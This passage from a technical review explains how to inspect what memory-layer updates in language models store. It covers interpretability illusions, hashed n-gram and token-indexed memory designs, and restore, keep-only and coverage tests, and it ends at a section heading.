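A large log can still mislead if all the text is of one kind. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed this with 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. They represented each sentence by a vector from BERT's last layer and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

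Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, it was most active on sentences that begin with a date and describe an event. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each list suggests a clear meaning, but the three meanings are unrelated. Across the four sources, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

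The annotators also read sets of random sentences and the top sentences for random directions in the vector space, without knowing which kind they were reading.

| What the ten sentences came from | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The comparison with random directions is the most damaging because it shows that a coherent list of sentences is not evidence that the model uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster differs between corpora.

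Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others made up 48% of all top examples. The illusion remained when the researchers removed these sentences, but an inspector should still check whether a slot's trigger examples also appear in many other slots' lists.

The same study found some patterns that held in all four sources. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often each word occurred in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily with activation in all four sources. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs in a single source, and far less often in all four. An inspector can run the same test with retrieval weights. It uses the whole range of examples instead of only the strongest.

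In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of text affects which sparse-autoencoder features look interpretable. They used two models and four corpora, and had language models describe the features and score the descriptions. Of 300 features sampled from the smaller model, 258 responded to at least one text from the Pile, a mixed corpus, but only 215 responded to any text from Wikipedia.

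The ranking of features was even less stable. On three of the four scores, the ten best features on one random draw of examples did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same corpus. Average scores hardly changed between draws, so this instability was not visible in them. Switching from the Pile to C4, another general web corpus, also reshuffled the top ten on at least one score, so specialised features cannot explain all of the variation.

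Each corpus contained only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, which would give the average memory slot about 39 reads. A larger sample might give more stable results, but many changed slots will have no more examples than this. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new random draws and reporting the corpus, the number of examples and how they were chosen. For slots, the inspector should write a description from one draw, then check it on a second draw and on a different kind of text.

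### Paraphrases and near-miss prompts

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that strongly activating examples show what accompanies an activation but not what causes it. The inspector can find what causes a slot to be read by changing one part of a prompt at a time. This also avoids the shortage of examples, since a few dozen prompts about the new fact may activate slots that millions of ordinary tokens do not.

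For the fact about the *Rising Damp* cat, a small set could look like this. The last column assumes that the model still reads the slot at the final token.

| Prompt | What differs from the fact | What the slot may respond to |
|---|---|---|
| "Rising Damp had a cat whose name was" | only the wording | the fact, or any part of it |
| "Rising Damp had a landlord whose name was" | the character | the series |
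| "Coronation Street had a cat whose name was" | the series | cats' names |
| "Coronation Street had a landlord whose name was" | both | names in general, or the phrase "whose name was" |
| "The capital of Austria is" | everything except the answer | an expected answer of "Vienna" |

If the model reads a slot on the first prompt and none of the others, retrieving it probably requires both the series and the cat. The inspector should repeat the set in several wordings, because the first four prompts share an ending. The wordings should not come from the training batch, or the test may only show that the slot responds to a memorised sentence. When two prompts are compared, only reads after the point where they first differ count as evidence.

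Deleting words takes less work, and a program can do it on every example. Geva and colleagues did this for 1,600 dense keys, removing the first, the last or a random token from each key's top 50 examples. Removing the last token changed the activation most. This effect was smaller in the upper layers, which fits the finding that those layers depend less on exact words. A memory slot's retrieval weight can drop to zero as soon as the slot leaves the top 32, so the raw score is a better measure of how much each word matters.

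A description of a slot needs two checks: whether inputs that fit the description retrieve the slot, and whether inputs that retrieve the slot fit the description. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that showing people only the strongest examples does not test whether the description also fits weaker ones, or whether every input that fits the description activates the unit. Suppose an inspector describes a slot as "the series *Rising Damp*". The model reads the slot on 36 of 40 new prompts about the series, but only 10 of 50 randomly chosen reads from the log are related to it. The description predicts reads well on prompts about the series but covers only a fifth of the slot's reads, and the update may also affect the model's answers on the rest.

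## Memory designs that make slots easier to trace

With trained product keys, an inspector has to run text through the model to find which inputs retrieve a slot. Other designs compute some or all of an entry's address from the text itself, so the inspector can identify at least some of the entry's inputs without running the model. How precisely the inspector can identify them depends on what the design uses to select the entry.

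| What picks the entry | What an inspector needs to find its inputs | What the context still determines |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | the tokenizer | usually a gate |
| A hash of the last few tokens | the tokenizer, the hash function and a large body of text | a gate |
| The current token, then the hidden state | a read log of texts that contain the token | which of the token's slots the model reads, and a gate |
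| Product keys, with slots written during reading | a log of the writes, which names the text that filled the slot | which slots the model reads, and a gate |
| Trained product keys | a read log of as much text as possible | which slots the model reads and, in Memory+, a gate |

### One entry for each token

The feed-forward layers of current models multiply two projections of the hidden state, coordinate by coordinate, before the output matrix. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replace one of the two with a row from a table U, which has one row for each token t in the vocabulary:

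output = W_d (silu(W_g x) ⊙ U[t])

This is the Memory+ formula with one known row instead of a weighted sum. The model reads the row for "Spain" wherever that token occurs and nowhere else. Google's released Gemma 3n model has a smaller table of this type, with 256 coordinates per row, alongside the ordinary feed-forward layer.

The factor silu(W_g x) still depends on the context, so an inspector must choose a gate to read a row as words, as with Memory+. Sadhukhan and colleagues also tried looking up the gate by token and keeping the other projection. In a 350-million-parameter model, this averaged 49.1% accuracy on eight tasks, compared with 50.9% for STEM and 49.7% for the ordinary dense model. Removing the context from the gate would make a row easier to read, but it seems to reduce accuracy.

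The STEM paper's main evidence that the rows carry facts comes from swapping them. Replacing the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" in every STEM layer changed the model's most likely next word after "The capital of Spain is" from "Madrid" to "Berlin". The top four probabilities also closely matched those for a prompt about Germany. In a longer test, the model wrote a paragraph about Berlin although the prompt still named Spain.

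If the two names have different numbers of tokens, their rows do not pair one to one. Sadhukhan and colleagues tried padding the shorter name, repeating its tokens, using only the most informative tokens of the longer name, and replacing every row with the average of the new name's rows. With such replacements, a prompt about the United States of America produced text about Prague or London. When the new name was California, a prompt about the United States produced text about Sacramento.

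These are all individual examples shown in the paper. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the edits as highly reliable, with few side effects, but report no success rate or measurements of side effects. The swap could work because the row for "Germany" contains "Berlin", or because the row only identifies the country and later layers supply the capital. STEM replaces a third of the feed-forward layers by default, so many dense layers remain that could supply it.

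A swap affects only particular positions in one prompt, while an update to the table affects every text that contains the token. Making the Prague edit permanent would mean rewriting the rows for "United" and probably "of", which the model also uses in many texts unrelated to America.

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, go further and remove the context from the feed-forward layers altogether. Each of these layers receives only the normalised embedding of the current token, the vector x₀ that enters the bottom of the model, while attention works on the residual stream as usual:

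x_{L+1} = x_L + Attn(x_L) + FFN(x₀)

A token therefore produces the same feed-forward output in every text. For a model with a billion parameters, 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, all the outputs fit into a 12.6 GB table. The vocabulary projection of an entry doesn't depend on a choice of gate, although later layers can still change the entry's effect.

The layer also has keys in the older sense, with 5,464 key-value pairs per layer in this model. An inspector can compute how strongly each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary activates a given key, then rank the tokens by strength. This gives a complete list of the key's triggers, which no sample of text can provide for a product-key slot.

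Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the tokens by these activations. They took the vector of each token's key activations in the lowest layer and applied k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into groups of near neighbours. They show clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places, and conclude that tokens with similar meanings use similar keys. They also computed a clustering coefficient for all 24 layers, which stayed high but dipped slightly in the middle layers. This coefficient shows that tokens form groups in the other layers too, but not what the tokens in those groups have in common.

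A simpler explanation for the clusters is that tokens with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, and similar inputs activate almost any set of keys, even random ones, in similar ways. Clustering the embeddings directly would show how much of the grouping comes from the keys.

In another experiment, Jaiswal and colleagues tested what the entries do by halving the output of all feed-forward layers. Accuracy fell by 70% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 39% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It fell by only 11% on HellaSwag and 4% on WinoGrande, both of which they class as reasoning tasks. They infer that the entries matter more for recall than for reasoning. The WinoGrande result adds little support because the unmodified model scored 52% on two-option questions, barely above chance. Jaiswal and colleagues also suggest editing facts through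 the keys but do not test this.

The design also makes the model worse at predicting text. A MemoryLLM model with 737 million total parameters had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size (lower is better).

### Entries addressed by the last few tokens

A single token is a poor address for a name such as "Walter Hagen". Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced, uses the last few tokens instead. Such a sequence of n tokens is called an n-gram. The layer works as follows:

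1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space.
2. It takes the n-grams that end at the current token, for instance the last two tokens and the last three.
3. For each length, several hash functions, called heads, turn the n-gram into row numbers, each in its own table.
4. It joins the retrieved rows end to end into one long vector e.
5. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 from e and the hidden state h, and multiplies the content by it.

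Leaving out a normalisation of both vectors, the gate and the gated content are

α = sigmoid(h · W_K e / √d), content = α · W_V e

where d is the width of h, and W_K and W_V are trained matrices. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so different n-grams must share rows. An invented layer with two heads shows the consequences. Let x and y be the numbers of the last two tokens.

| Last two tokens | x, y | Row in head 1: (3x + y) mod 7 | Row in head 2: (x + 2y) mod 11 |
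|---|---|---|---|
| "walter hagen" | 5, 9 | 3 | 1 |
| "rising damp" | 2, 11 | 3 | 2 |
| "british open" | 6, 3 | 0 | 1 |

After "Walter Hagen", the model reads row 3 of the first table and row 1 of the second. Of these two rows, it reads only the first after "Rising Damp" and only the second after "British Open". Suppose an update raises the score of "golf" by 4 through each row. After "Walter Hagen", with a gate of 0.25, "golf" gains 0.25 × 8 = 2. After "Rising Damp", with a gate of 0.05, it gains 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 from the one changed row. An inspector who looks only at row 3 would find "golf" in a row that the model also reads when processing a text about a television series.

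Two recently released models use such tables, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of table compression by researchers who work for neither developer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15. Each layer has eight heads for every n-gram length from two to four tokens, so it reads 24 rows per token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in Wu's experiment, has one such layer, with eight heads for two-token n-grams and eight for three-token n-grams. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Qwen model as using hashed n-grams with a context gate.

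In the DeepSeek model, an estimated 600 possible token pairs share each row of a two-token table, though most of them never occur in real text. The tables take up 203 GB at roughly one byte per number, which is about 790 million rows of 256 numbers. If the 48 tables are equally large, each has 16.5 million rows, and the 99,092 merged tokens form 9.8 billion pairs. An inspector can list a row's pairs with only the tokenizer and the hash function. Sequences of three or four tokens are too numerous to list, but an inspector can hash a large corpus and collect the ones that occur, which takes much less compute than running the model.

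The joined address is far more precise than any single row. If the hash functions behave like random ones, two different pairs will practically never share all eight rows, so an inspector can recover training phrases from the changed set alone. Suppose an update changes 1% of the rows in each two-token table. The probability that all eight rows of a pair absent from training are in the changed set is 0.01⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. Among 9.8 billion pairs, we would expect about 0.000001 such false matches. The pairs whose eight rows all changed are therefore almost certainly the pairs in the training text, provided that the update changed every row it read. We derived this from the design, and an engineer could easily check it on a model like Wu's.

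An inspector who knows the phrase still doesn't know how much of the row reaches the residual stream. Chen and colleagues recorded the gates in the DeepSeek model while it answered the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?". The gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Over 4,000 such questions, rows that had occurred more than 1,000 times in a reference corpus accounted for 32% of the two-token reads in block 2 but only 3.8% of the importance, a measure that combines the gate with the size of the row.

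The same row can also have very different gates in different sentences. One row that the model reads after "a good" had a gate about 7.5 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason" (57 times as large when squared and summed over the model's four parallel residual streams). For a typical row in block 15, the 90th-percentile read had 4.3 times the squared gate of the 10th-percentile read. A list of the phrases after which the model reads a row should therefore include the gate for each example.

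This gate is easier to handle in one way than the gate in Memory+ or STEM. It multiplies the whole content by a single number for each residual stream, so it changes how strongly the row acts but not how the row's vocabulary projection ranks words. This holds exactly for the content that the DeepSeek model adds. The Qwen model also keeps the original Engram's short convolution, which mixes the current position's content with the content from 3, 6 and 9 tokens earlier, so a row can affect the layer's output a few words after the phrase that addressed it.

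Chen and colleagues also found that setting all the tables in the DeepSeek model to zero lowered its accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works, from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. The model needs the tables as a whole for this knowledge, but as with the STEM swap, the result doesn't show whether a row holds the author of *The Pianoplayers* or only identifies the book for later layers.

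### Entries that the context chooses among

In these designs, each token or short phrase has only one address, so a single entry must serve all its meanings. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several slots. The token still determines the row, but a router uses the hidden state to score the slots in that row and reads the highest-scoring few, commonly two. The largest model trained in the paper has 12 slots per row.

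An inspector can therefore identify the exact token but needs a read log to learn which uses of that token retrieve a given slot. The log needs to cover only texts that contain the token, so a few hundred sentences with the word "bank" can reveal more about a slot in the "bank" row than millions of random tokens. If the model was trained with an optional step that groups similar tokens into shared rows, the log must cover texts for every token in the group.

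Li and colleagues show one router that retrieves the same slot for two sentences that use "bank", "bug" or "drive" in the same sense, and a different slot for a sentence that uses the word in another sense. They also tested for this pattern on 670 pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. The test covered all 144 routers in the large model, one for each combination of memory layer and attention head.

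For each router, they compared the full distribution of weights over the slots and, separately, the overlap in the two slots it selected. If routing follows meaning, the distributions and the selected slots should both differ more between the sentences of a changed-sense pair than between those of a same-sense pair. On average, the distributions differed more in 117 of 144 routers (81%), and the selected slots differed more in 110 (76%).

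This goes well beyond the displayed examples. But a router counts as positive however small the difference is, and the 144 results are not independent, because all the routers saw the same sentences. Sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic, so the routers may respond to the topic instead of the sense. Pairs with the same topic and different senses would help separate the effects of topic and sense. Li and colleagues call the evidence descriptive and say causal interventions are still needed.

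A MoME slot's effect is harder to read than its address. The layer adds the slot's vector to the attention values at a word's position, so the effect appears at whichever tokens attend to that word, possibly much later in the text.

### Slots written while the model reads

In the fast-weight memory of Zhao and Jones, a log can record which token last wrote to each slot. The memory has 262,144 slots, and the model reads eight of them per token in each layer. At each position, the model stores a vector for the next token under the current token's query, so a slot written at a digit records which digit follows.

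Zhao and Jones traced these records in a needle-in-a-haystack test, where a model must find a small piece of information in a long text. They hid five codes, each with a six-digit number, in a passage of about 4,000 tokens. They let a small model read the passage four times, then asked it for one of the numbers. The answer was 964876. For each digit, they displayed the 16 slots that the model retrieved in two memory layers, with the text that had last updated each one.

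Most of the slots pointed to the right place in the passage. For the second digit, 13 of the 16 had stored the correct next token. The others stored tokens from the numbers of other codes or from unrelated sentences, but the model still gave the right answer. Zhao and Jones explain this as a consensus in which the correct slots compensate for the wrong ones. That cannot be a simple majority vote, since only seven of the 16 slots were correct for the first digit. The retrieval weights and the gates of the two layers, which the display does not include, must also matter. An incorrect slot therefore does not necessarily mean that the model will give an incorrect answer.

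The label on a slot also describes only its latest write. If v is the vector to store, v̂ the layer's present output, g the gate and sᵢ the retrieval weight, then a write from one token moves slot i by

Δvᵢ = g · sᵢ · (v − v̂)

With eight equal weights and a fully open gate, the slot and the layer's output each move by an eighth of the error. Most of the slot's earlier content remains, which may partly explain why rereading helped so much. In many of the tested configurations, accuracy rose from below 10% after one reading to above 50% after two.

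These traces cover what the model has just read rather than lasting knowledge. When Zhao and Jones let the memory adapt to six types of text in turn, from mathematics to patents, the improvement on one type often disappeared as the model read the next. The model also adjusts its keys as it reads, so the same input may later retrieve different slots. An inspector therefore has to save the write log along with the table.

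### The limits of a known address

In a token-indexed table, the model can read only the rows for tokens already in the text. The question "Who was the first US-born winner of the British Open?" does not contain "Walter" or "Hagen", so the rows for these names cannot help the model produce the first word of the answer. Only a row for a token in the question, such as "Open" or the question mark, could supply "Walter" directly, and the model also reads those rows in many other texts.

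A hashed table does somewhat better because the question ends in the four-token sequence "the British Open?" (if each word and the question mark are one token each). But "Who won the 2019 edition of the British Open?" ends in the same sequence, so the model looks up the same rows, and only the gate can keep "Walter" out of the answer. A rewording of the first question that ends in "born in the US?" would need a separate write, as in *User as Engram*.

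A product-key slot can avoid both problems because its query reflects the whole question, but nobody can list all the inputs that retrieve it.

Engineers who expect to inspect their updates may still prefer a hashed table, since its changed rows can show which phrases the model was trained on. But the name "Walter Hagen" has the same address in "Walter Hagen was born in" and "Walter Hagen died in". An inspector who finds that an update changed the rows for the name may still not know whether the model learned his birthplace, his place of death or only that he was a golfer.

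## Testing a reading by changing the slots

Suppose a changed slot has "Vienna" at the top of its word list, and the model reads the slot on questions about the cat in *Rising Damp*. These two facts don't establish that the slot holds the cat's name. The word list shows what the slot contributes and the trigger examples show when, but neither shows how the model would have answered without the slot. The retrieval weight may be too small to matter, a later layer may overwrite the contribution, or many other slots may supply the same word. Even a decoder that recovers an edited answer from the weights doesn't show which slots the model relies on. To find out, the inspector has to change the slots and ask the question again.

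### Three tests

The tests require the tables from before and after the update, and a list of the slots that supposedly hold the fact. We call these the explained slots.

1. **Restore.** Take the new table and copy the old values back into the explained slots. If the model loses the fact, the explained slots are necessary for it.
2. **Keep only.** Take the old table and copy in the new values of the explained slots. If the model still knows the fact, these slots are sufficient for it.
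3. **Consequences.** Ask both modified models paraphrases of the question, questions whose answers follow from the fact, and questions that the fact should not affect.

Restoring old values is better than setting the slots to zero, because zeroing also erases whatever they held before the update. Restoring also differs from a swap like the one in STEM, which shows that other content can change the answer but not which content produced the original answer. The inspector should measure the probability of the complete answer and let the model write its own reply, because the probability can rise a lot without changing what the model writes.

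### Necessary and sufficient

The restore test and the keep-only test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same slot. In the invented example below, two changed slots, A and B, raise the score of "Vienna". Each number is the lead of "Vienna", meaning its score minus the highest score of any other word. The model answers correctly when the lead is positive. With the old table, the lead is −2.

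| Values in the table | Each slot adds 5 | Each slot adds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both old | −2, wrong | −2, wrong |
| Both new | +8, right | +1, right |
| A restored, B new | +3, right | −0.5, wrong |
| B restored, A new | +3, right | −0.5, wrong |

When each slot adds 5, the two are redundant. Restoring only A or only B leaves the answer unchanged, so testing one slot at a time makes both look unnecessary, although restoring both removes the fact. When each slot adds only 1.5, restoring either one removes the fact, but neither can produce it alone.

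Redundancy is likely in real updates. If a hundred slots store the same information at different strengths, few of them will be individually necessary. The inspector should therefore restore slots in groups, ranked as in the search for the smallest sufficient set, and add more slots until the model stops giving the answer. The gap between the size of a core set and the number of slots that must be trained would also fit with redundancy, though Lin and colleagues did not test this by restoring slots.

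### Coverage

A yes-or-no result hides how much of the update the inspector has explained. We define coverage as the share of the update's behavioural effect that remains when only the explained slots keep their new values:

coverage = [b(explained slots new) − b(old table)] / [b(new table) − b(old table)]

Here b is a measure of behaviour chosen in advance, such as the average probability of the right answer over a set of test questions. Zero means the explained slots have no effect on their own, and 100% means they reproduce the whole effect. The formula is modelled on one that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* to measure how much of a lost answer returns when part of a damaged computation is repaired.

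Suppose an update changes 500 slots and an inspector has explained 40 of them. The model gives "Vienna" these probabilities:

| Table | Probability of "Vienna" |
|---|---|
| Old table | 0.02 |
| New table | 0.82 |
| Only the 40 explained slots new | 0.62 |
| The 40 explained slots restored, the other 460 new | 0.50 |

The update raises the probability by 0.80, and the explained slots alone raise it by 0.60, so their coverage is 75%. Restoring the explained slots leaves only the other 460 updated, and these raise the probability by 0.48, a coverage of 60%. The two figures add up to 135% because the two groups partly duplicate each other. Reporting only the 75% would hide that most of the effect remains when the explained slots are restored.

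Coverage also depends on the scale. With log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities, the same results give coverages of 81% and 72%. If the update hardly changed the behaviour, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little. Coverage can also exceed 100% if the unexplained slots make the answer less likely.

A high coverage score needs two more checks. First, the inspector should repeat the calculation with random groups of 40 changed slots that the model reads on the same questions, matched for retrieval weight and size of change. If these groups typically reach 70%, then 75% for the explained slots is unremarkable. Second, the inspector has to test the description of the slots separately, because coverage depends only on which slots are chosen, and a false description of the right slots gets the same score as a true one. This test requires writing down what the description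 predicts on new prompts before running them.

### Choosing prompts for the consequence test

A small set for the *Rising Damp* cat might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What did they call the cat in Rising Damp?" | "Vienna" |
| Reversed question | "Which television series had a cat called Vienna?" | "Rising Damp" |
| Two-step question | "The cat in Rising Damp shares its name with the capital of which country?" | "Austria" |
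| Same subject, different fact | "Who played the landlord in Rising Damp?" | unchanged by the update |
| Different subject, shared slots | a prompt from the read log | unchanged by the update |

The inspector should first test the fully updated model on the two-step question. If that model also fails, the failure is evidence about the update and can't be used to judge the choice of explained slots.

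A reversed question tests inference only if the fact never appears in that direction in the training batch. One of the paraphrases that Lin and colleagues show already goes from the cat's name to the series, so a model trained on it might answer the reversed question from that sentence alone.

Prompts whose outputs should stay the same are best chosen from those in the read log that retrieve the changed slots for other reasons. A prompt that retrieves none of the changed slots cannot reveal a side effect, so a thousand random prompts may all pass without testing anything.

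### A small model with one main site per fact

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) contains the most detailed intervention study of a memory of this general kind. It uses an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, which form about 40,000 single facts. A model must also answer two-step questions, such as where a certain person's employer has its headquarters. The answer to the first step, here the employer, is called the bridge.

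Niu compared four small models, training each five times. One is an ordinary dense transformer with 12 layers. Another, the loop model, passes its hidden states four times through the same three layers. The other two add to these designs a shared memory that the model reads three times while computing an answer.

This memory contains 128 small expert networks instead of slots with one key and one value vector each. A router picks two experts at each read. Each expert has 320 internal units, and each unit has an output row that works much like a value vector. On average, about 312 facts share an expert. Niu calls the strongest row of a fact's main expert the fact's site.

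In the model with both loop and memory, the main expert received between 0.93 and 0.98 of the router's weight. Niu then tested whether the model needed it, on about 100 facts per run:

| Intervention | Facts still recalled, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Suppress the main expert at every read | 16.9% |
| Suppress it at the first read only | 80.8% |
| Suppress a different expert | 100% |
| Suppress a random site outside the memory | 98.8% |

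The main expert is therefore necessary for most facts, but a test can easily miss this, as the first two rows show. The model reads the same expert again in later passes, so blocking one read often leaves the answer unchanged. The same could happen in Memory+, where three layers share one pool of values. Restoring a value in the table is a more reliable test than blocking the slot in one layer, because it changes every read of that value.

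The runs also varied widely around the average. With the main expert suppressed at every read, one run recalled 2% of the facts and another recalled 46%.

Niu next edited individual facts by changing the bridge. If u_new and u_old are the rows of the output matrix for the new and old bridge, the edit adds a multiple of

d = (u_new − u_old) / ‖u_new − u_old‖

to a single row of the main expert. Niu increased the multiple until the direct question gave the new answer. The value difference in this experiment is therefore readable by design, since it points towards one word and away from another. A value difference produced by training has no such guarantee.

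On facts that the loop-and-memory model answered correctly with high confidence, the edit always changed the direct answer, and 98.9% of the two-step answers changed with it. Niu compared all four models on another set of facts, selected without requiring high confidence. In that comparison, a two-step answer counted only if the direct edit had worked and the new answer was exactly the one implied by the new bridge.

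| Model | Direct edit succeeded, range of five runs | Two-step answer followed, range of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 0.00–0.03 |
| Loop | 100% | 0.04–0.30 |
| Dense with memory | 68–100% | 0.71–0.96 |
| Loop with memory | 74–100% | 0.78–0.92 |

The dense model shows why a direct question is not enough. Every edit succeeded on the direct question, but almost none produced the implied two-step answer. In three of the five runs, 24% to 33% of the two-step answers changed, but nearly always to something other than the implied answer. Counting every change as a success would therefore have included damage caused by the edits.

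The gap between the dense model and the memory models is hard to interpret. The test used two-step questions of a kind that the dense model can memorise, and the dense model scored close to chance on two-step questions that it could not have memorised. If it never looks up the bridge when answering, no edit to the bridge could carry over to the two-step answer, wherever the edit is made. Niu also edited a different kind of weight in the models without memory, and did not search the loop model for a better place to edit. The results show that a fact in a memory can feed into later reasoning, but not that facts in dense layers never can.

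#### Side effects depend on which facts share the site

In the loop-and-memory model, an edit changed about 0.1% of randomly chosen unrelated answers on the high-confidence set, and about 1.5% on a fixed set of 50 other facts. Facts with the same main expert moved far more often, depending on how similar their hidden states were to that of the edited fact:

| Cosine similarity to the edited fact | Answers that changed |
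|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

An inspection that sampled only random facts would have missed nearly all of this.

Niu also varied the number of rows in each edit. Changing all 320 rows of the expert worked no better than changing one, on both direct and two-step questions. But it changed 78–92% of answers about other facts with the same main expert, compared with 6–30% for the one-row edit. Two updates can therefore perform equally well on questions about the new fact but differ greatly in how they affect other facts.

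In a separate experiment, Niu deleted random parts of the memory. Removing a quarter of the expert weights left recall of single facts at 99.7%, but accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions fell from 81% to 52%. Removing half left single-fact recall at 79% and two-step accuracy at 2%. A restore test that uses only the direct question may likewise miss a partial loss, so it should also include two-step questions.

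These results come from a toy task with a vocabulary of 2,202 words, and Niu does not claim that they carry over to models trained on natural language. The finding least likely to transfer is that each fact is concentrated at one site. A router that picks two experts out of 128 limits where a fact can be stored, whereas sparse memory finetuning spreads its training over hundreds of slots.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

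Researchers had long checked claims about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. In 2023, Hase and colleagues showed that this check fails for dense feed-forward layers. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer predicts the answer, then restores the original outputs of a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time.

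Layers with larger tracing effects were not better places to edit, although they should have been if facts were easiest to change where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

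The ROME result alone is less striking than it seems from these figures, because edits scored above 96% in every layer but the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and with different aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so.

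Wang and Veitch (2025) went further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using attention heads instead of feed-forward layers. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the ones that control truthful answers. With that method's simple edits, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each group of heads, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to finetuning across the whole model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were as effective when edited alone.

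Successful training of memory slots is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Sparse memory finetuning can teach a fact through the slots that TF-IDF selects, but a random choice among the slots that the question reads might work as well. An engineer could test this by training both selections with the same budget. Writing a new answer into a slot doesn't confirm a reading of that slot either, since the same edit might succeed in many other slots.

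This objection applies less to the restore and keep-only tests because they use only values that the table contained before or after the update, rather than searching for a new value that works. They can show that the update's effect comes from certain slots, but not that those slots were the natural place to store the fact or that the model stored none of it elsewhere.

In a later study, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that an edit's location can affect how well it lasts, even if it matters little for whether the edit works. They agreed with Hase and colleagues that methods like causal tracing often lead to edits no better than those made without localization, but they tried a different way of choosing layers. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the hidden states and picked the feed-forward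 layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. These seem to be the layers that look up the fact, rather than the later ones that turn it into an answer.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question was multiple-choice. After these edits, fewer of the old answers also came back when Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the original answers for half of the edited facts and tested the other half. Both checks would suit memory slots. A slot set that passes the keep-only test in the wording of the training text but fails in multiple-choice form may store a way of completing a sentence rather than a fact that the model can use.

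### Do the neurons hold knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raised a more basic objection. (Jingcheng Niu, the first author, is not the Niu of the knowledge-graph study.) They applied the neuron search of Dai and colleagues to grammar instead of facts, and found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". These neurons were as localised as those for facts. Setting them to zero clearly shifted the probabilities, but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, they cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases.

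The plural neuron also affected words that merely tend to appear with plurals. Suppressing it made "scattered" less likely, although the word can also go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns do not count as knowledge.

ROME changed the answer to the original prompt far more reliably, in at least 96% of cases, but its edits did not generalize well to related prompts. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name a lawyer as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

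The toothache example is more convincing. In the other, nobody had edited the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so a model that had fully learned the new fact would have two correct ways to finish the sentence and could reasonably give the familiar one. A reversed question is a fair test only when no older, stronger association competes with the new answer. "Which television series had a cat called Vienna?" meets this condition, but "Vienna is" can also be completed with "the capital of Austria".

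An inspector doesn't have to settle whether a slot can hold "knowledge", which depends partly on what the word means. But the objection does imply that a rise in the answer's probability is not enough, and that tests must distinguish a stored fact from a mere association between words. One way is to use a prompt for which a fact and an association would lead to different answers. If the new values raise the probability of "Vienna" after "The landlord in Rising Damp was called" almost as much as after the question about the cat, the slots have linked the word to the series, and "the cat's name" is too specific a description of what they store.

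## Explaining a changed set by hand or with a language model

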